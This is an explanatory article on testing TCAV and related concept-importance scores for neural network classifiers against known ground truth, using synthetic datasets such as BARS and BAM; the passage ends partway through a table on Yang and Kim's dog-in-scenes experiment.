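# Checking Global Concept Explanations of Neural Networks Against Known Ground Truth

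## How a network is scored for its use of a concept

A global concept explanation is a number for how much a human idea, such as stripes, matters to a neural network's predictions for a whole class of inputs, such as photographs of zebras. People want such numbers because a network can make correct predictions for odd reasons. For example, zebras tend to stand on dry grass, so a classifier that had learned mainly the grass would still label most zebra photographs correctly, and people couldn't tell from its accuracy on those photographs that it was relying on the grass.

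The best-known method for telling the two cases apart is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. It is still in use. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) applies it to image classifiers, a network that predicts income from census tables, language models, and models that handle images and text together.

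### Activations, gradients and two kinds of explanation

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations. It helps to treat them as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. At the end, the network produces a score for each class, called a logit, which a final step usually turns into a probability.

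TCAV splits the network at a layer the analyst chooses. For an input x, f(x) denotes the activations at that layer, and hₖ denotes the rest of the network, which maps those activations to the logit of class k. If k is the zebra class, the zebra logit of a photograph x is hₖ(f(x)).

The gradient of a function at a point gives the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. The gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels of one photograph can be shown as a saliency map, in which the brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score most. This is a local explanation because it concerns a single prediction. More generally, a local attribution is a number that measures how much one feature or concept contributed to one prediction.

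Averaging local explanations over many photographs does not explain how a network recognizes zebras in general when the features are pixels, because the same pixel may lie on a striped flank in one photograph and on sky in the next. Kim and colleagues also objected that users of a saliency map cannot choose which concept it explains. A user may want to know about stripes in particular, but the map only marks regions. They developed TCAV to address both problems. It produces a global score, a single number for a concept's importance to a class.

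### From example pictures to a direction

In this method, a concept is a property that people can name, and the analyst defines it for the network with a set of example inputs that show it. For stripes, the set might contain photographs of striped cloth, fences and wallpaper. The network doesn't need to have had "striped" as a label, and it doesn't need to be retrained. The sets can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures from an image search for some of their concepts, and Wenkmann and Garreau put the average set size at about 50 for Broden, an annotated image collection that many studies take their concepts from.

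The analyst also collects random examples, usually from the training data, and runs both sets through the network up to the chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier learns a weight for each activation, plus an offset, so that the weighted sum plus the offset is positive for striped pictures and negative for random ones. These weights and the offset define a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the vector of length one that is perpendicular to this boundary and points toward the striped side.

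Several kinds of linear classifier work. The original code defaults to a support vector machine, and logistic regression is a common alternative. A simpler method subtracts the average activations of the random pictures from those of the concept pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau found that these methods produce very similar vectors. They recommend subtraction when the main need is a stable direction, because it gives the least variable CAV for a given amount of computing.

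If the classifier accurately separates pictures it has not seen, the layer encodes the concept, meaning that the concept can be read off the activations. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, report typical accuracies of 80 to 95% and kept only CAVs that reached at least 90%. High accuracy does not show that the network uses the concept, that is, that changing the concept would change the output. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, also make this distinction, treating accuracy as evidence of encoding and requiring a further step to establish use.

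### From a direction to a score

That further step is to ask what happens to the zebra logit when the activations of a real zebra photograph move slightly along the CAV. The rate of change is the conceptual sensitivity of the photograph:

S(x) = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v

Here v is the CAV, ∇hₖ(f(x)) is the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the activations, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. Suppose the layer has only two activations, the gradient at some photograph is (2, −1), and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). Then S(x) = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a step of length 0.1 in the striped direction would raise the zebra logit by about 0.04.

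To get from single photographs to the class, Kim and colleagues count. The sign-based TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs whose conceptual sensitivity is above zero:

TCAV score = (number of class inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of class inputs)

A score near 1 means that a small step towards stripes raises the zebra logit for nearly every zebra photograph, and a score near 0 usually means that it lowers it. A score of 0.5 is neutral. The count uses only the sign of each sensitivity. Take five zebra photographs and two networks, with invented sensitivities:

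| Photograph | S(x) in network A | S(x) in network B | Counts as positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | yes |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | yes |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | yes |
| 5 | −4 | −4 | no |

Both networks score 4/5, or 0.8. The first photograph's sensitivity is a thousand times larger in network A than in network B, but the count is the same. The average sensitivity is about 1.2 in network A and about −0.8 in network B, so by that measure stripes push network A towards the zebra class and network B away from it.

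Kim and colleagues noted in 2017 that one could use a measure that takes magnitude into account. *Concept-based Interpretability*, a later documentation page for the explanation library Captum, describes a magnitude score alongside the sign count, which is the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of the absolute values of all sensitivities. This score is 0.72 for network A and 0.01 for network B.

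Conceptual sensitivity has no natural scale, as Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best of both worlds*, so it is hard to say whether a value of 10 is large. Counting signs instead gives a share between 0 and 1, which is easy to read and to compare across classes.

The choice of layer also matters because a CAV describes only one layer. Nicolson and colleagues exclude layers that are followed only by linear steps. For such a layer, the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient is the same for every photograph, and so is the sensitivity. The score for a single CAV can then only be 0 or 1, however weak the concept's influence.

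### The significance test

The method always yields a vector, even when random pictures replace the striped ones. The classifier still finds some boundary, and the zebra photographs have sensitivities along the perpendicular to it. Kim and colleagues therefore added a statistical test. They repeat the training many times, typically 500, with a fresh batch of random examples each time, which gives many scores for the same concept. A two-sided t-test then compares the mean of these scores with 0.5. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the p-value a result must reach when there are several tests. In their experiments the test removed some odd results, including high scores for dots in the zebra class at one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier.

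In the released code, the function *plot_results()*, which draws the charts of scores, instead compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs in a two-sample t-test, with a threshold of p = 0.05 and no correction for the number of tests. (It draws a non-significant result as a bar of height 0.01 with an asterisk, which a reader could mistake for a very low score.) Schrouff and colleagues noticed the mismatch, consulted the method's inventors and followed the code. Nicolson and colleagues also compare with random CAVs, using 30 CAVs per concept, a version of the t-test that allows unequal variances, and a threshold of 0.01.

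The choice often makes little difference, because random CAVs tend to score close to 0.5. They can score lower, though, because an input with a sensitivity of exactly zero counts as not positive. If the gradient is zero for a fifth of the zebra photographs, random CAVs score 0.4 on average, because a random CAV is as likely to point one way as the opposite way and so half of the remaining four fifths come out positive on average. A concept that also scores 0.4 is then significantly negative by the test in the paper but indistinguishable from noise by the test in the code. The code's test seems better here because it uses a measured neutral point instead of a fixed 0.5.

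Neither version tests how large an effect is. If 500 runs give a mean of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the t-statistic is about 4.5 and the result is highly significant, though the score is barely above the neutral value of 0.5. All the runs also share the same concept pictures, so the test accounts for chance in the random draw but can't show whether the "striped" pictures happened to share something besides stripes.

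Later work examined how much the score depends on which random examples are drawn. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, an analyst may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved that the variance of the CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and that the variance of each conceptual sensitivity shrinks with it. But the variance of the score often stops falling, because some inputs have a sensitivity so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV flips its sign and changes the count. Averaging over several runs helps, so Wenkmann and Garreau recommend many runs of modest size, much as Kim and colleagues had advised.

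Schnoor and colleagues prefer a different remedy because splitting the examples among many runs makes each CAV noisier. They train one CAV on all the examples and replace the hard count with a smooth function, under which a sensitivity near zero contributes about one half. With a suitable setting, and assuming normally distributed noise, this gives the same expected score as the repeated runs with no more variance. Both remedies address the score's consistency, but a consistent score could still be wrong.

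### Saturation and integrated gradients

Conceptual sensitivity is a gradient, and gradients have a known weakness as measures of importance. Suppose a network's output depends on a single quantity x, say the amount of striped texture in the picture on a scale from 0 to 10, through an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(5 − x))

The output is 0.007 with no stripes (x = 0), 0.5 at x = 5, and 0.993 at x = 10. The stripes cause the whole increase, since the function has no other input. Yet the slope at x = 10 is only 0.007, compared with 0.25 at x = 5, so a little more or less stripe makes almost no difference to the output. This is an example of gradient saturation, in which the gradient at the actual input is close to zero even though the feature produced the output.

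Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example in which the gradient is exactly zero. Their function rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and is flat from then on, so at an input in the flat part the gradient method assigns the only variable no importance at all. They proposed integrated gradients as the repair. The method starts from a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for missing information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up the gradients met on the way. The attribution of feature i is

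IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral contains the slope with respect to feature i at each point on the line, and the factor in front is how much that feature changes along the line.

For the sigmoid with baseline 0 and input 10, the integral includes the steep middle of the curve as well as its flat ends, and the attribution is 0.993 − 0.007, or about 0.987. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Five steps, at x = 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, give 0.980 here. For real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, though a translation system needed up to 1,000.

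The attribution equals the change in the output in this example because integrated gradients satisfy a property called completeness, which means that the attributions of all the features add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The attributions are therefore in the same units as the output, unlike a bare gradient. The programmer can also use completeness to check the calculation, because if the sum is off, the number of steps was too small.

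Attributions depend on the baseline, however. If the sigmoid's baseline had been 5, the same input would have received an attribution of 0.493, half as much. Sundararajan and colleagues advise using a baseline that has a near-zero output and carries no signal of its own. A near-zero output is not enough, because a photograph of a microscope with a few maliciously chosen pixel changes can score near zero for "elephant". If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope.

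Completeness also does not determine how to divide the credit between features. Consider the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assign all of this increase to x₁, the smaller input. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the features can be switched on, assigns one half to each. Both divisions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either seems "somewhat subjective". They use further requirements to single out the straight-line path of integrated gradients, for instance that two features with the same role and the same values receive the same attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that several later sets of axioms lead to the same method, and that each restricts in advance which kinds of attribution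 are considered.

TCAV's S(x) is a slope at the end point, like the slope of the sigmoid at x = 10. Schrouff and colleagues point out that a positive sensitivity could accompany a rise in the prediction from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9. Kim and colleagues take the gradient of the logit, before it is turned into a probability, which removes the flattening caused by that last step but not the flat stretches in the layers underneath. Schrouff and colleagues responded by extending integrated gradients to concepts, a method they call integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS).

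### Why a plausible score is weak evidence

When Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two well-known image classifiers, it rated stripes as important for zebras and red as important for fire engines. They took this as agreement with common sense. But people expect stripes to matter because of what they know about zebras, and they would expect the same even if the network had learned to rely on the grass. A faulty method that gave high scores to every concept typical of a class would also match that expectation.

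Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model arrived at its prediction. They argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

Surprising scores are no easier to judge. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Kim and colleagues found a rather high score for a type of aneurysm at the mild grade, although doctors treat it as a sign of a more severe grade. They point out that the network often graded mild cases one step too high, which is consistent with the score. This is circumstantial evidence that the score is right, and it is better evidence than agreement with expectations, but the score could still be an error of the method that happened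 to match the network's mistakes.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found responses to social scenes in a dead fish. The paper describes a similar result for BERT, a language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. A simple classifier trained on this network's activations still told positive from negative film reviews with better than trivial accuracy. The first half of TCAV trains the same kind of classifier, so a usable CAV does not prove that the network learned the concept in training.

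The TCAV significance test does not cover this case, because it replaces the concept pictures with random ones and leaves the network unchanged. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends a comparison that keeps the pictures and scrambles the network. TCAV scores can be misleading even for a trained network. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal from vertical bars, using data in which colour was unrelated to orientation, and colour still received a significant TCAV score in two of the three layers.

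They could recognise that result as a mistake only because they had made the data and knew that colour was irrelevant. Nobody has that knowledge about a zebra classifier trained on ordinary photographs, so a wrong score would look the same as a correct one. Kim and colleagues saw the need for a case with a known answer from the start. Their own paper includes an experiment with captions written into the pictures, where they could estimate separately whether the network relied on the caption or the image.

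## What counts as the true importance of a concept

To check a concept score, a researcher needs to know the right answer, or ground truth, from another source. Researchers obtain it in several ways, which can give different answers about whether the same concept is important in a given network.

The differences are easy to see in BARS, a set of simple artificial images that Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) built to test explanations in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. Each image shows one red or green bar, either horizontal or vertical. The network usually has to report the orientation, and colour is the concept under test. Because a program draws the images, the researcher can decide how often each colour goes with each orientation, and can redraw any bar in the other colour without changing anything else.

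### What the training task settles

Suppose half the bars of each orientation are red and half are green. A guess based on colour alone is then right half the time. If a trained network gets every test image right, it must be using orientation, since nothing else in the image predicts the label.

The design of the task can prove that an accurate network uses a necessary feature, but not that it ignores a useless one such as colour. Training doesn't directly penalise a dependence on colour that causes no errors, so a network could be slightly more confident about green bars and still classify every image correctly.

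*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) describes a problem with using synthetic data to test explanations of single predictions. When an explanation disagrees with the importance built into the data, either the explanation is wrong or the model learned something else, and the test doesn't show which. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) addresses this by distinguishing the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model's predictions. It judges explanations by the model's behaviour, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation. That is the right standard for TCAV too, because TCAV is meant to describe the network.

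### Removing the feature or reversing it

One way to examine the network itself is to test it on altered images, as Kim and colleagues did in their 2017 caption experiment. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a different rate of wrong captions for each network, and then measured accuracy on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, they inferred that the network had been using the picture. They called this an approximate ground truth. It is approximate because a network that classifies pictures accurately without captions may still use captions when they are present.

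A stricter test reverses the feature's correlation with the label in the test set. For example, 90% of horizontal bars might be red and 90% of vertical bars green in the training set, while in the test set only 10% of horizontal bars are red and 10% of vertical bars green. The accuracy of a network that classifies by colour alone would fall from 90% to 10%, while that of a network that classifies by orientation alone would stay at 100%.

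Accuracy is a coarse measure because it changes only when the predicted class changes. Removing a feature also tends to produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) point out that accuracy may fall because the input is unusual, and that retraining on the altered images gives a different network from the one under study. The result also depends on what replaces the missing feature. The orientation network that Schrouff and colleagues trained in 2021 gave a black image a 62% probability of being vertical and a white image 100%, though neither contains a bar.

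### Changing only the concept

Goyal and colleagues propose a finer measure, the causal concept effect (CaCE). It is the average change in a model's output when only the concept changes:

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the network's output for an image I, such as the probability that the bar is vertical. C is the concept, in this case colour, with 0 for red and 1 for green, and E is the average over images. The do-operator, a notation from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that somebody sets the colour and leaves everything else unchanged. The first term is the average output after painting every bar green, and the second is the average after painting every bar red.

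Take one vertical and one horizontal bar, each in both colours, with these invented probabilities of "vertical":

| Bar | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Horizontal | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The network's average output is (0.90 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.60 for green and (0.80 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.45 for red, so the CaCE of colour is 0.15. The CaCE of orientation, calculated from the same four outputs, is (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 − (0.10 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.65. The network classifies all four images correctly, so reversing the colours would not change its accuracy, even though colour affects its output.

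When the researcher can redraw each image with only the concept changed, the average difference over these pairs is exact, and Goyal and colleagues call it the ground-truth CaCE. Nobody can rerun the process that produced a photograph, so for photographs they approximate the change with a generative model. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definition to language models, together with a version for single inputs called the individual causal concept effect. In the table, the individual effect of colour is 0.10 for the vertical bar and 0.20 for the horizontal one.

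Someone who can't redraw the images may be tempted to take the average output for the green bars that happen to be in the data and subtract the average for the red ones. This is the plain conditional difference:

E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0]

The conditional difference compares a classifier's average output on green bars and on red bars as they occur in the data. It lacks the do-operator, so when colour and orientation are correlated, it includes the effect of orientation. Suppose the data contain 100 horizontal bars, 90 of them red and 10 green, and 100 vertical bars, 90 of them green and 10 red. Suppose also that the classifier's average output is 0.90 for green vertical bars, 0.30 for green horizontal bars, 0.80 for red vertical bars and 0.10 for red horizontal bars. The average output is then 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.84 for green bars and 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.17 for red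 bars. The conditional difference is 0.67, and most of it comes from orientation. The causal concept effect (CaCE), which is the average change in output when colour is switched from red to green and orientation is held fixed, is only 0.15.

By this measure, a network that ignores colour completely can look even more dependent on colour than the network that uses it. If it gives 1 for every vertical bar and 0 for every horizontal one, its CaCE for colour is 0, but the conditional difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This could easily happen in practice, since Goyal and colleagues found that a network trained on such a 90/10 split still learned to ignore colour when it had enough data.

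CaCE is an average, so it depends on the population of images. If nine in ten bars were vertical, the CaCE of colour in the table would be 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.11 instead of 0.15. Averaging also lets opposite effects cancel. For example, a network might answer "vertical" for green vertical bars and red horizontal bars, and "horizontal" for the rest. Changing a bar's colour would always reverse the answer, yet with equal numbers of each orientation the CaCE of colour would be zero. Averaging the absolute changes would give 1, but would lose the direction of the effect.

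### Comparing two networks

Yang and Kim observe that nobody knows exactly how important a feature is to an ordinary network, but that researchers can make it matter more to one network than to another. They did this with scene photographs that had objects pasted into them. With BARS, a researcher can train one network to report colour and another to report orientation, so colour should matter more to the first.

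The model contrast score (MCS) is a concept's score in the network that needs it minus its score in the network that doesn't. Yang and Kim introduced it partly because a method that scored everything zero would otherwise do perfectly on irrelevant features. But scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give the same MCS as scores of 0.5 and 0, so the MCS alone can't show that an irrelevant concept has received a neutral score. It also relies on separate evidence that the concept matters more to one network, and Yang and Kim checked this by removing objects and scenes and measuring accuracy.

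### Reading importance from the arithmetic

If the model is simple enough, its formula gives each concept's contribution directly. Suppose someone writes a classifier for the bars by hand, with the logit for "vertical" equal to 6v + c − 3, where v is 1 for a vertical bar and c is 1 for a green one. Colour adds exactly 1 to the logit of a green bar and nothing to that of a red bar. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) similarly reconstructs each class score of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, as a sum with one term for each concept.

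 The terms are exact for the reconstructed score, and they describe CLIP itself only as well as the reconstruction does.

Even when a concept's contribution can be calculated exactly, it depends on the coding and the unit. If the programmer codes red as −1 and green as +1, halves the weight on colour and adjusts the constant, the classifier stays the same, but colour now contributes +0.5 to a green bar and −0.5 to a red one. Only the difference between green and red, which is 1 in both versions, is independent of the coding. The unit matters because an effect that is constant in logits varies in probabilities. Adding 1 to the logit raises the probability of "vertical" by about 0.07 for a horizontal bar and 0.03 for a vertical one.

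Most networks have no such formula. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes a training objective that moves a network towards one by making the total effect split into a sum over concepts. But this training changes the model, so it can't supply the ground truth for an already trained network.

### From an irrelevant label to a neutral score

Tests of TCAV on the bars often rest on a short argument:

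1. The label does not depend on colour.
2. So the network ignores colour.
3. So colour should receive a neutral score.

The researcher can make the opening premise true by construction and confirm it by counting the red and green bars in each class.

A network can depend on colour without making mistakes, so its dependence on colour has to be checked separately. Schrouff and colleagues did this in 2021 by changing only the colour of the bar in each test image and recording the absolute change in the orientation network's output. The mean change was 0.0011, or about a tenth of a percentage point. Because these are absolute changes, increases and decreases can't have cancelled out. For practical purposes, this network's predictions do not depend on colour.

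The check still has a small gap because it uses probabilities, whereas Kim and colleagues defined TCAV on logits. When the probability is near 0 or 1, a large change in the logit barely changes it. For example, raising the logit from 7 to 9 raises the probability by only 0.0008. A network could therefore pass the check even if its logit still changed with colour.

Whether a concept with no effect gets a neutral score depends on the scoring formula. If colour had exactly no effect along the CAV, every conceptual sensitivity would be zero. Zero does not count as positive, so the sign-based score would be 0 instead of 0.5. Schnoor and colleagues note that a concept with a negative influence on every image also scores 0. If the effect is tiny but not zero, the score depends only on how often the effect is positive and can fall anywhere from 0 to 1.

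This step also assumes that moving the activations along the CAV corresponds to repainting the bar. Schrouff and colleagues cast doubt on this assumption, because in their experiments they could find a visually identical image whose activations lay on the opposite side of the concept boundary, with the prediction unchanged. The conclusion is therefore best understood as a requirement for a good importance score. People will read a high score for colour as a sign that the network relies on colour, which would be false for this network.

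### Encoded but unused

The orientation network's predictions didn't depend on colour, but its activations still encoded it. Schrouff and colleagues trained CAVs for colour on the network's three layers, and in every layer these separated red from green in new images with 100% accuracy, where chance is 50%. In the network trained to report colour, the CAVs for orientation reached only 59%, 54% and 51%. A concept that a network doesn't use may thus remain fully readable from its activations or nearly vanish from them, and a researcher can't tell in advance which will happen.

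Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, prove that a network may not use a concept even if a classifier can read it from the activations. Their example also applies to the bars. The activations consist of two numbers, one for colour and one for orientation, and the output depends only on the orientation number. A classifier can read colour perfectly, but changing the colour never changes the output. They call such a concept "decodable". They use "encoded" for a weaker property, which is that the activations carry some information about the concept, whether or not a given type of classifier can extract it.

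They define use as a difference in the distribution of outputs between two settings of the concept. This is more sensitive than CaCE, which compares only the averages, but it still misses the network that reverses its answer whenever the colour changes. If the images include equal numbers of each orientation, half the network's answers are "vertical" under either colour. Only comparing each image with its own repainted version reveals the dependence.

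The mismatch also occurs in larger models. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. It reads the count from parts of the activations and replaces those parts to see whether the answer changes. In the middle layers, replacing the parts belonging to the objects changed the answer, although the count was hard to read from them. In the final layer, the count could be read from these parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer. A CAV's accuracy can therefore understate or overstate a concept's role.

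### Two cues that each suffice

Now let every vertical bar be green and every horizontal bar red. Color and orientation each predict the label perfectly, so we can't tell from the training task which one the network uses. Suppose it uses both and answers "vertical" unless the bar is horizontal and red.

Painting a green vertical bar red doesn't change the answer, and neither does turning it horizontal, but doing both does. For the vertical class, each concept therefore has an effect of zero on its own, even though the two together produce the answer. For a red horizontal bar, either change alone switches the answer to "vertical". Averaged over both classes, the CaCE is 0.5 for colour and 0.5 for orientation.

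The population of images matters a great deal. TCAV uses only the images of one class, so its score and a CaCE averaged over all images may be answers to different questions.

*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) constructs features of this kind in real networks and treats equal credit as the correct answer. Equal credit is reasonable when the cues play the same role, but it is a rule for dividing credit, and removing a single feature could not reveal it. A later paper on language models, *Walk the Talk?* (2025), describes a related failure. If a person's race is deleted from a question, the model may still infer it from the name, so the deletion doesn't remove the concept. Replacing the stated race with another is less vulnerable to this problem, and the paper proposes future work on changing correlated concepts together.

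### Concepts that exclude each other

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their definition assumes a concept can change while all others stay the same, and that this may fail for mutually exclusive concepts. If "red" and "green" are separate concepts, for example, nobody can make a red bar green while keeping it red. The natural fix is to treat colour as one concept with two values and measure the effect of changing red to green. That comparison may be little help in predicting how the network would treat a blue bar.

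When one concept changes, others sometimes ought to change as well. If someone altered the education in a job applicant's CV, the work history might no longer make sense. *Walk the Talk?* defines a concept's effect with all other concepts fixed, whereas Toker and colleagues let a change spread to the concepts that depend on it. Both results can be right and still differ, because only the second includes effects that pass through other concepts. For BARS the two definitions agree, since painting a bar has no effect on its orientation.

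### Common in a class but irrelevant to the model

Goyal and colleagues give the example of street photographs in which cars and bicycles often appear together. A classifier may recognise bicycles so well that editing out the cars barely changes its output. Cars are typical of the bicycle class, but their CaCE is then near zero. The 90/10 bars have the same structure, with green typical of the vertical class.

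A high score for cars would reflect the fact that cars appear alongside bicycles in the photographs, but it would wrongly imply that the classifier relies on them. A developer who believed the score might spend time collecting bicycle pictures without cars to fix a dependence that does not exist.

### Scores on different scales

Even a correct ground truth can mislead if the reader compares it number for number with a score on another scale.

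| Measure | Range | Value when the concept has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-based TCAV score | 0 to 1 | 0.5 by convention, but 0 if every sensitivity is exactly zero |
| CaCE on a probability | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute change in a probability | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy after removal | 0 to 100% | Same as before removal |

Goyal and colleagues report that TCAV gave colour a score of zero on balanced bars, and they call this the expected result for an irrelevant concept. Zero would be the expected result on the CaCE scale, but TCAV's score is based on signs, so zero could also mean that green lowers the output for every image.

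Rescaling the TCAV score as 2 × score − 1 would move its neutral point to zero and give it the same range as CaCE. The two would still measure different things, because TCAV counts signs and ignores the size of an effect.

The scale also affects the model contrast score. For the sign-based score, Schrouff and colleagues put the ideal contrast at 0.5. The network that needs the concept should score 1, and the network that doesn't should score 0.5. A contrast of 1 is worse, because the irrelevant concept must then have scored 0 instead of 0.5. For a score whose neutral value is zero, a larger contrast is a better sign.

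Toker and colleagues avoid the problem of units by comparing rankings. Their measure, order-faithfulness, is the share of comparisons between two concept changes in which the explanation correctly identifies the one with the larger true effect. In the table of four predictions, orientation has a CaCE of 0.65 and colour 0.15, so any method that scores orientation higher passes. This makes the test fair to methods with arbitrary scales, but lenient. Scores of 0.91 for orientation and 0.90 for colour would pass, though they suggest that the two matter almost equally.

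## How TCAV scores compare with known importance

Researchers who have tested the sign-based TCAV score against known importance disagree about how good it is. In a 2019 benchmark it outperformed every saliency method, but another paper from that year reports a score of 0.76 for a colour that had no effect on the network's output. Been Kim, the first author of the original TCAV paper, co-wrote both papers and two later ones with mixed results, so the disagreement is not between the method's inventors and its critics. Much of it arises because the experiments required different things of the score.

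### Picture or caption

In their 2017 caption experiment, Kim and colleagues tested only whether TCAV could identify which of two concepts was more important, the picture itself or the word written at the bottom of it. They trained four networks, each on pictures with a different noise level, which was the fraction of captions replaced with a random word. At a noise level of 0, every photograph of a cab carried the word "cab", and at 0.3, three in ten carried a random word such as "rabbit" instead. The networks' accuracy on pictures without captions served as the approximate ground truth.

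Kim and colleagues made the CAV for the picture from photographs of the class. For the caption's CAV, they kept the word and shuffled all the other pixels, so that only the text was recognisable.

For cabs, accuracy without captions was high at every noise level, which suggests all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. The TCAV score for the picture was also high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, presumably because unreliable captions forced the networks to learn what cucumbers look like. The TCAV score for the picture rose too. The cucumber result is stronger evidence for TCAV, because a method that always rated the picture highly would also have been right about cabs.

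The experiment used only four networks, though, and Kim and colleagues judged the match from charts, without a measure of agreement. Accuracy and TCAV scores are also on different scales, so the experiment can show that a score moves in the right direction, but not that it has the right value.

They also tested whether people could get the same answer from saliency maps. Fifty people recruited online each did six tasks, one for each pairing of the three classes with the two kinds of map (integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of a picture). In each task, participants looked at four pictures with their maps, rated on ten-point scales how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and said how confident they were. Participants identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were about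 as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map gave the right impression, the other didn't.

None of the participants saw TCAV scores, so the result counts against saliency maps but doesn't show that people would have done better with TCAV.

### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim wanted a test with more realistic pictures and a numerical result. They made their 2019 dataset, BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods), by cutting objects out of one photo collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. It has ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with 1,000 pictures for each pairing and 100,000 in all. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the scene can't be predicted from the object. Yang and Kim left out scenes that already contained one of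 the objects, since a dog in the background would have spoiled the test.

They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, both with the ResNet-50 architecture, and then checked what each network needed by removing parts of the test pictures:

| Network | Accuracy on full pictures | Only the relevant part left | Only the irrelevant part left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object classifier | 91.1% | 93.1% | 9.7% |
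| Scene classifier | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

Guessing among ten classes gives about 10% accuracy, so each network failed completely without the part it was supposed to use. Each did slightly better without the other part. Objects clearly matter more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier, so a good explanation method should give them a higher score for the object classifier. Yang and Kim measured this difference with the model contrast score (MCS), which is G(f₁) − G(f₂), where f₁ is the network that needs the concept and f₂ is the other one. G is the importance the method assigns to the concept, calculated only from pictures the network classifies correctly, so that the network's mistakes do not count against the explanation. For a saliency map, G is the average brightness of the pixels inside the object after the map is rescaled to 0–1. For TCAV, G is the TCAV score.

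TCAV had the highest MCS, just ahead of GradCAM, which draws a coarse heat map from the gradients at a network's last convolutional layer. The other saliency methods, including integrated gradients, were further behind.

This ranking partly reflects the methods' scales. If a method gives objects a score of 0.2 in the first network and 0.1 in the second, its MCS is 0.1. A method that gives 0.8 and 0.4 has an MCS of 0.4, although objects score twice as high in the first network under both methods. Yang and Kim introduced the MCS partly because different methods may use different scales, but subtraction removes only a constant offset. A score that measures a share of pictures can easily reach 0 or 1, which gives it an advantage over one that averages pixel brightness.

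### A dog in more and more scenes

Yang and Kim's other experiment with BAM avoids the problem of scale. They trained ten scene classifiers on pictures with a pasted dog. For one network, the dog was in every bamboo forest picture and nowhere else, so it gave the label away. For the next, it was in all the pictures of two scene classes, and so on up to the tenth, where it was in every picture and was useless as a clue. They then measured how well each network recognised bamboo forests with the dog and without it:

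| Share of scene classes with a dog | Accuracy with dog | Accuracy without dog | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 78% | 19 |
| 20% | 98% | 77% | 21 |
| 30% | 96% | 81% | 15 |
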